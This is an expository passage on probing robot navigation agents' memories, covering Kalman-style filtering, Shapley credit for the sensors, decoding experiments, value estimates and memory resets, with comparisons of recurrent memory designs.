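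The agent that succeeded had evidently adapted to the way the robot moves. It may predict where each command will take it, or it may just have learned habits that suit a slow-braking robot, such as slowing down well before a turn. Either would explain why agents with the wrong training failed.

### Prediction and correction

Engineers often track a robot's position with a Kalman filter, which repeats two stages. It first predicts the new position from the last estimate and the command. Then it moves the prediction part of the way towards the sensor reading:

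$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\,(z - \hat{x}^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

Here $\hat{x}^-$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the reading, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of their expected errors. The gain $K$ is close to 1 when the sensor is much more reliable than the prediction and close to 0 when it is much less reliable.

Suppose a robot was 2.00 m along a corridor and its last command should have moved it 0.50 m. Its predicted position is 2.50 m, with a typical error of 10 cm. The sensor reads 2.30 m, with a typical error of 5 cm. The gain is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8, so the filter moves the estimate 80% of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 2.34 m. If the sensor's typical error were 20 cm, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would be 2.46 m.

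Janny and colleagues looked for signs of a similar process by disturbing their agent in simulation. In some tests they changed the robot's response time, damping or top speed, so it no longer moved as it had in training. In others they added errors to its odometry. These disturbances have different units, so the researchers converted them all to the distance the robot departs from its expected path.

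For example, a robot commanded to drive at 1 m/s for two seconds should cover 2 m. If its top speed is only 0.9 m/s, it stops 20 cm short. An odometry reading that is 10% too high over 2 m is also wrong by 20 cm. Since the two disturbances are treated as equally large, we can compare how much harm each does.

Odometry errors did the most harm, as expected if the agent corrects its predictions. If the robot moves differently than predicted but its odometry is right, the agent can detect the 20 cm gap from the next reading and make up for it. But if the odometry is wrong, the correction itself introduces the error.

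But an agent that made no predictions and relied only on its odometry would show the same pattern. The test is good evidence that the agent steers by sensor feedback and can tolerate some unfamiliar motion. It is weak evidence for a Kalman-like mechanism, because it does not separate the effect of the prediction from that of the sensor reading, or show that the agent weighs one against the other.

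Researchers could test for prediction by freezing the odometry reading for a second while the robot keeps moving. If the position decoded from memory kept advancing at about the right speed, the network would be predicting. To test the weighting, they could train agents with different amounts of odometry noise and give each the same false reading. If the networks had learned something like the gain $K$, those trained with noisier odometry should shift their position estimates less.

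This uncertainty arises because nobody designed the mechanism. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Continuous Navigation via Memory-Augmented Kalman Filtering* (2026) describes a drone navigation network with both stages built in. One part predicts the next state from the drone's motion, and a gate combines that prediction with evidence from observations to prevent drift. Researchers can switch off either part of such a network, but in the NAVER robot's GRU they would first have to find out whether the parts exist.

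### How much each sensor contributes

Janny and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide credit among the robot's five inputs. These inputs are whole sensors, whereas Dwivedi and colleagues had ranked hundreds of memory units by their value to a decoder. Five inputs have only 32 combinations, so comparing them all is far more practical than it would be for 512 units.

Odometry and the range scan mattered most, while colour images mattered little. The range scan comes from depth cameras and shows where the walls and furniture are, so the agent still relies heavily on seeing the geometry of its surroundings.

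A point-goal agent has no object to recognise, so it doesn't need most of the information that colour adds. The colour image and the range scan also show many of the same obstacles, so the credit for detecting those is split between them, and the network may have learned to use mainly the scan because distances are easier to turn into actions. Colour might still matter where the scan fails, such as in front of a glass door, but an average over ordinary episodes would barely show this. In the dirty-lens tests of *RobustNav*, too, a point-goal agent with clean depth images barely needed colour, while one without them depended on it.

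### Replacing the laser-based localisation

The localisation system also scored low in the Shapley analysis. Yet when the researchers replaced the laser-based position estimate with one computed from images, success fell from 100% to 42.9%, or from 14 to 6 successes in a subset of 14 episodes. The 100% slightly overstates the laser-based agent's success rate, since it averaged 92.5% over 80 episodes, but a drop this large would be very unlikely if the swap made no difference.

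Shapley values and the swap measure different things. As long as odometry and laser localisation agree, localisation adds little to odometry, so its Shapley value is low. After the swap, the localisation input still carries a position, but its errors may be larger or follow a different pattern from those in training. That would be another case of spoofing, through an input that the network has learned to rely on.

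The robot's odometry kept working throughout, and the Shapley analysis ranked it among the most important inputs. A network that could detect a bad position estimate should have relied on odometry instead, but this one evidently could not do so reliably. This is evidence against flexible filtering, in which the agent detects that a sensor has become unreliable and gives it less weight.

It doesn't count against a Kalman filter with fixed settings. The filter in the corridor example has a gain of 0.8 because it is set for sensor errors of about 5 cm. If the sensor's error suddenly rose to 50 cm, the filter would still move its estimate 40 cm in the wrong direction. The agent may likewise have learned in training how much to rely on each input, with no adjustment afterwards.

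The swap also gives little evidence about whether cameras can locate a robot well enough for navigation. Further training with the image-based estimates might restore much of the lost performance, as some extra training with a dirty lens did for the colour agent in *RobustNav*. Copying the odometry reading into the localisation input would be another useful test. The agent would lose its second source of information without receiving a contradictory one, so any failures would show how much it needs that source.

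### Learning direction from images

A network could also locate the goal directly from images, without a localisation system. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) tests how well networks learn to do this. Its simulated agents receive a picture taken at the goal and the current camera view, but no position reading, so they have to compare the two pictures to find the direction of the goal.

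The agents had 1,000 steps to stop within 1 m of the place in the picture. Some could slide along walls after hitting them, while others stopped on contact, which is more realistic. The researchers also froze each agent's image network and trained a decoder to predict the goal's position and orientation relative to the camera. The last column gives the share of predictions within 1 m and 10° of the true values.

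| How the network compares the images | Sliding | Success rate | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then compares | Yes | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| | No | 13.2% | 8.7% |
| Stacks them into one input | Yes | 83.6% | 18.4% |
| | No | 31.7% | 12.5% |
| Matches small patches, after training on relative position | Yes | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| | No | 81.7% | 92.1% |

The patch-matching network learned to estimate relative position before the agent learned to navigate, and it stayed fixed afterwards, so its 92.1% is unsurprising. An agent with the same network but without this pretraining never reached a goal, apparently because the navigation reward was too weak a signal to train the network.

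The network with stacked images learned a little about relative position from reward alone. Monaci and colleagues find that agents with better decoding scores also tend to navigate better, but these agents' networks differ in design, and a better design could improve both scores without one causing the other. The stacked-image agent reached 83.6% of its goals when it could slide, although precise positions were rarely decodable. A rough direction may be enough while the agent is far away, since it can look again after every step.

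Sliding affected what the agents learned to see as well as how they moved. Monaci and colleagues took a stacked-image agent trained with sliding and trained it further without sliding. It reached 65.7% success, compared with 31.7% for an agent that had never been able to slide, and its decoding score was also higher (18.2% against 12.5%). The researchers suggest that agents that keep getting stuck rarely see the goal up close, so they get little practice at comparing the two images.

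These results suggest another reason why colour contributes little on the real robot. The robot's colour network also learned from navigation reward, and it always had two position estimates, so it had little need to learn the harder skill of finding its position in images. The low Shapley value therefore describes this particular agent, and a network with better visual training might get more from the same camera.

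### Obstacles and future positions in the robot's memory

Janny and colleagues also trained decoders on the robot's memory. One recovered an occupancy map of the 3 m by 3 m area around the robot. This result looks clearer than the mixed one from the simulated agent with a depth camera, but the task was easier. The simulated agent's decoder had to draw everything within 2.5 m of the agent's whole path, including rooms it had left long before. The robot's map extends only 1.5 m from its centre to each side, and the latest range scan covers much of it.

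The map therefore shows that the memory holds the robot's immediate surroundings, as one would expect in an agent that relies on its range scan. Comparing this map with one decoded from the latest scan alone would show how much of it comes from earlier observations. Any advantage of the map decoded from memory should appear mainly in places the robot has seen but can no longer see, such as the floor behind a cabinet it has just passed.

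Other decoders predicted where the robot would be over about the next 6 seconds. The researchers tried three methods, with errors of 0.767, 0.564 and 0.441. The most accurate one received the robot's memory, the goal and, for each predicted position, the action that the robot took just before reaching it.

Knowing the actions makes the path much easier to predict. If someone knows that a robot will drive forward for two seconds, turn left and drive forward again, they can sketch its path without knowing its goal. The error of 0.441 therefore measures how well the decoder can turn known commands into a path. This result is consistent with the network having learned how the robot moves, but it can't show that the memory already contained the commands.

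The larger errors are a better guide to whether the memory contains a plan. But as with the blind agent's position 10 steps ahead, an accurate prediction doesn't have to come from a plan. The robot's speed, the goal's direction and the nearest obstacles may be enough to predict most of its path. A plan would be easier to detect at a junction where the robot could go either way. If the robot's choice could be predicted from its memory before it slowed down or began to turn, the prediction would depend on more than its current motion.

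The researchers did not find reliable plans over longer distances. The agent may not make them, because it can often choose one stretch of the route at a time, using a range scan to avoid obstacles and a steady indication of where the goal is. It could also hold a plan in a form that the decoders missed, or store only the next doorway instead of a complete path.

Decoding a future position also doesn't show that the robot uses that information. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* comes closer to testing whether an agent uses what its memory contains. Jin and Jia trained a recurrent agent to solve simulated mazes and identified the directions in its memory most closely related to its behaviour. When they disturbed those directions, the agent navigated much worse. A similar test on the NAVER robot would alter the part of its memory that predicts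 a left turn and check whether the robot turns right instead.

### Value estimates

The agent has a built-in decoder. Besides the layer that chooses actions, a second layer uses the memory to estimate the value of the current situation. This value is the total reward the agent can still expect, with later rewards counting less. Reinforcement learning uses the estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

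A good value estimate requires some knowledge of the route ahead, because the agent is usually rewarded in part for shortening the walkable distance to the goal, which depends on where the walls and doors are. Janny and colleagues found that the estimate jumped when the robot changed its route, and they relate these jumps to long-term planning. If they are right, the memory may contain an estimate of how much of the trip remains, even though it contains no full path.

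A jump in the value estimate is hard to interpret because the estimate combines the chance of success with the distance left. Park and colleagues give their extended agent a reward of 2.5 for success and 1 per metre of progress, minus 0.01 per decision, and discount future rewards by 1% per decision. Suppose the robot moves 0.25 m towards the goal at each decision and is certain to arrive. With 5 m to go, the value is about 6.4. If a closed door leaves only a 10 m route, the value rises to about 9.6, because the robot can earn progress reward over more metres. If the closed door also makes failure likely, the value may fall instead.

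The jumps come from a single episode, so they are more an illustration than a result. A stronger test would compare the estimate with the true walkable distance across many route changes, and check whether the estimate changes before or after the robot turns. A change before the turn would be better evidence that the network had revised its route, because a change that comes only afterward could be caused by the new view.

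Even then, the value layer would not control the robot. In Park and colleagues' design, the two layers are independent and read the same memory. The value estimate can shape that memory during training, but after training, deleting the value layer would not change the robot's actions.

Park and colleagues also found reason to doubt such estimates in unfamiliar situations. They fine-tuned the agent in simulation to move among people, and it succeeded in 89.5% of episodes in empty buildings and 76.2% in crowded ones. They then added a store of up to 512 moments from earlier episodes, each with a score for how well things turned out. At every step, the agent looks up the five stored moments most similar to its current memory.

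In denser crowds that moved in new ways, the agent succeeded 56.4% of the time using moments stored during training, and 60.0% using moments collected in the new setting and scored by their actual outcomes. Scoring by the agent's own value estimates instead gave almost the same success rate, 59.6%, but more collisions with people (4.00 on the study's count, compared with 3.24 when scoring by actual outcomes). The value estimates were evidently still useful for reaching the goal, but they predicted danger poorly.

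### Clearing the memory

To test how much the robot depends on its past, Janny and colleagues cleared its memory during episodes. Clearing it every 3 seconds lowered success from 100% to 75%, so the robot still reached most goals with at most 3 seconds of memory. The 100% again comes from the small set of 14 episodes, and the drop from the agent's average of 92.5% is only 17.5 points.

The blind simulated agent kept improving with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. The robot needs less memory because it can see the obstacles around it and receives its position from two sources. A brief memory still helps it judge its speed, for example, or avoid a table leg that has just left the scan.

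Each reset erased the robot's memory, but it also restarted the coordinates, so the robot's current position became the new starting point and the goal's coordinates changed to match. This could help the robot by removing the odometry error built up since the last reset. The 75% may therefore understate the harm done by losing memory.

The restart may also help explain why success was only 40% when the researchers never cleared the memory near the goal, much lower than when they cleared it regularly throughout. If only memory mattered, keeping it intact for the final approach should have helped. Perhaps a reset near the goal gave a lost robot a fresh start with an accurate goal a short distance away, and without that reset the robot could not recover.

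Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Two other reset conditions gave 80% and 85%, and all four figures are multiples of 5, which suggests 20 episodes per condition. If so, 40% and 75% are 8 and 15 successes, and a gap that large would occur about one time in twenty even if the conditions did not really differ.

Separating the two effects would require two more tests. One would restart the coordinates but keep the memory, and the other would clear the memory but keep the coordinates. Clearing the memory would give the network unfamiliar input, as shortening the blind agent's memory did, so that test would work best on an agent trained with such resets.

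### Giving agents a longer memory

In later work from the same laboratory, *Kinaema* (Sariyildiz, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a larger memory by replacing the GRU's single list of numbers with 20 longer lists, which a transformer updates after each image. The network is shown a picture of a place it passed earlier and has to work out where that place is relative to its current position, which a point-goal agent never has to do. Sariyildiz and colleagues report that, in simulated navigation, the larger memory helped most with goals more than 15 m from the start. They could also decode the structure of the scene from the memory.

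In *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context*, Weinzaepfel, Wolf and colleagues (2026) then changed how this network learns and called the result Chimera. They first trained a teacher network that can look back at every earlier image but has to summarise them in a memory of the same size. The recurrent network learned to reproduce these summaries while seeing only one new image at a time. The networks receive images and odometry. The table shows how often they correctly located the place in the picture.

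| Network | Size of memory | After 200 images, within 1 m and 10° | After 200 images, within 2 m and 90° | After 800 images, within 1 m and 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 3,100 numbers | 12% | 56% | 4% |
| Kinaema | 61,400 numbers | 21% | 63% | 10% |
| Chimera | 61,400 numbers | 38% | 65% | 22% |
| Teacher | All earlier images | 44% | 72% | 16% |

Memory size alone doesn't explain these differences. Chimera has the same design and memory size as Kinaema, yet its precise answers are right nearly twice as often. Another recurrent network, xLSTM, had a memory of about 2.4 million numbers but scored only 8% after 200 images, lower than the GRU. A network can therefore have a poor decoding score because it didn't learn to store the information during training, even though its memory had room for it.

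The GRU does much better by the looser standard. After 200 images, it can place more than half of the views within 2 m, but it usually can't recover the exact position and angle. If the GRU in Janny and colleagues' robot is similar, decoders might recover roughly where the robot has been, but not a path precise enough to follow. This comparison is imprecise because the GRU in the table was trained specifically to remember places, while the robot's GRU was trained to reach goals.

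Agents can also keep old observations outside the network. In *RANa* (2025), an agent retrieves images from earlier trips, possibly by other robots, and compares them with its goal. As with PoliFormer's stored records, researchers could test which images the agent uses by replacing them and checking whether its route changes.

An agent that remembers a maze's layout better does not necessarily explore it better. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained agents for legged robots to explore mazes and gave some of them a memory with separate cells for different positions. These agents covered about as much of the maze as agents with ordinary recurrent memories. But only the position-based memory retained the layout, and when the researchers reconstructed the maze from it, the error was a third of that for the ordinary memories.
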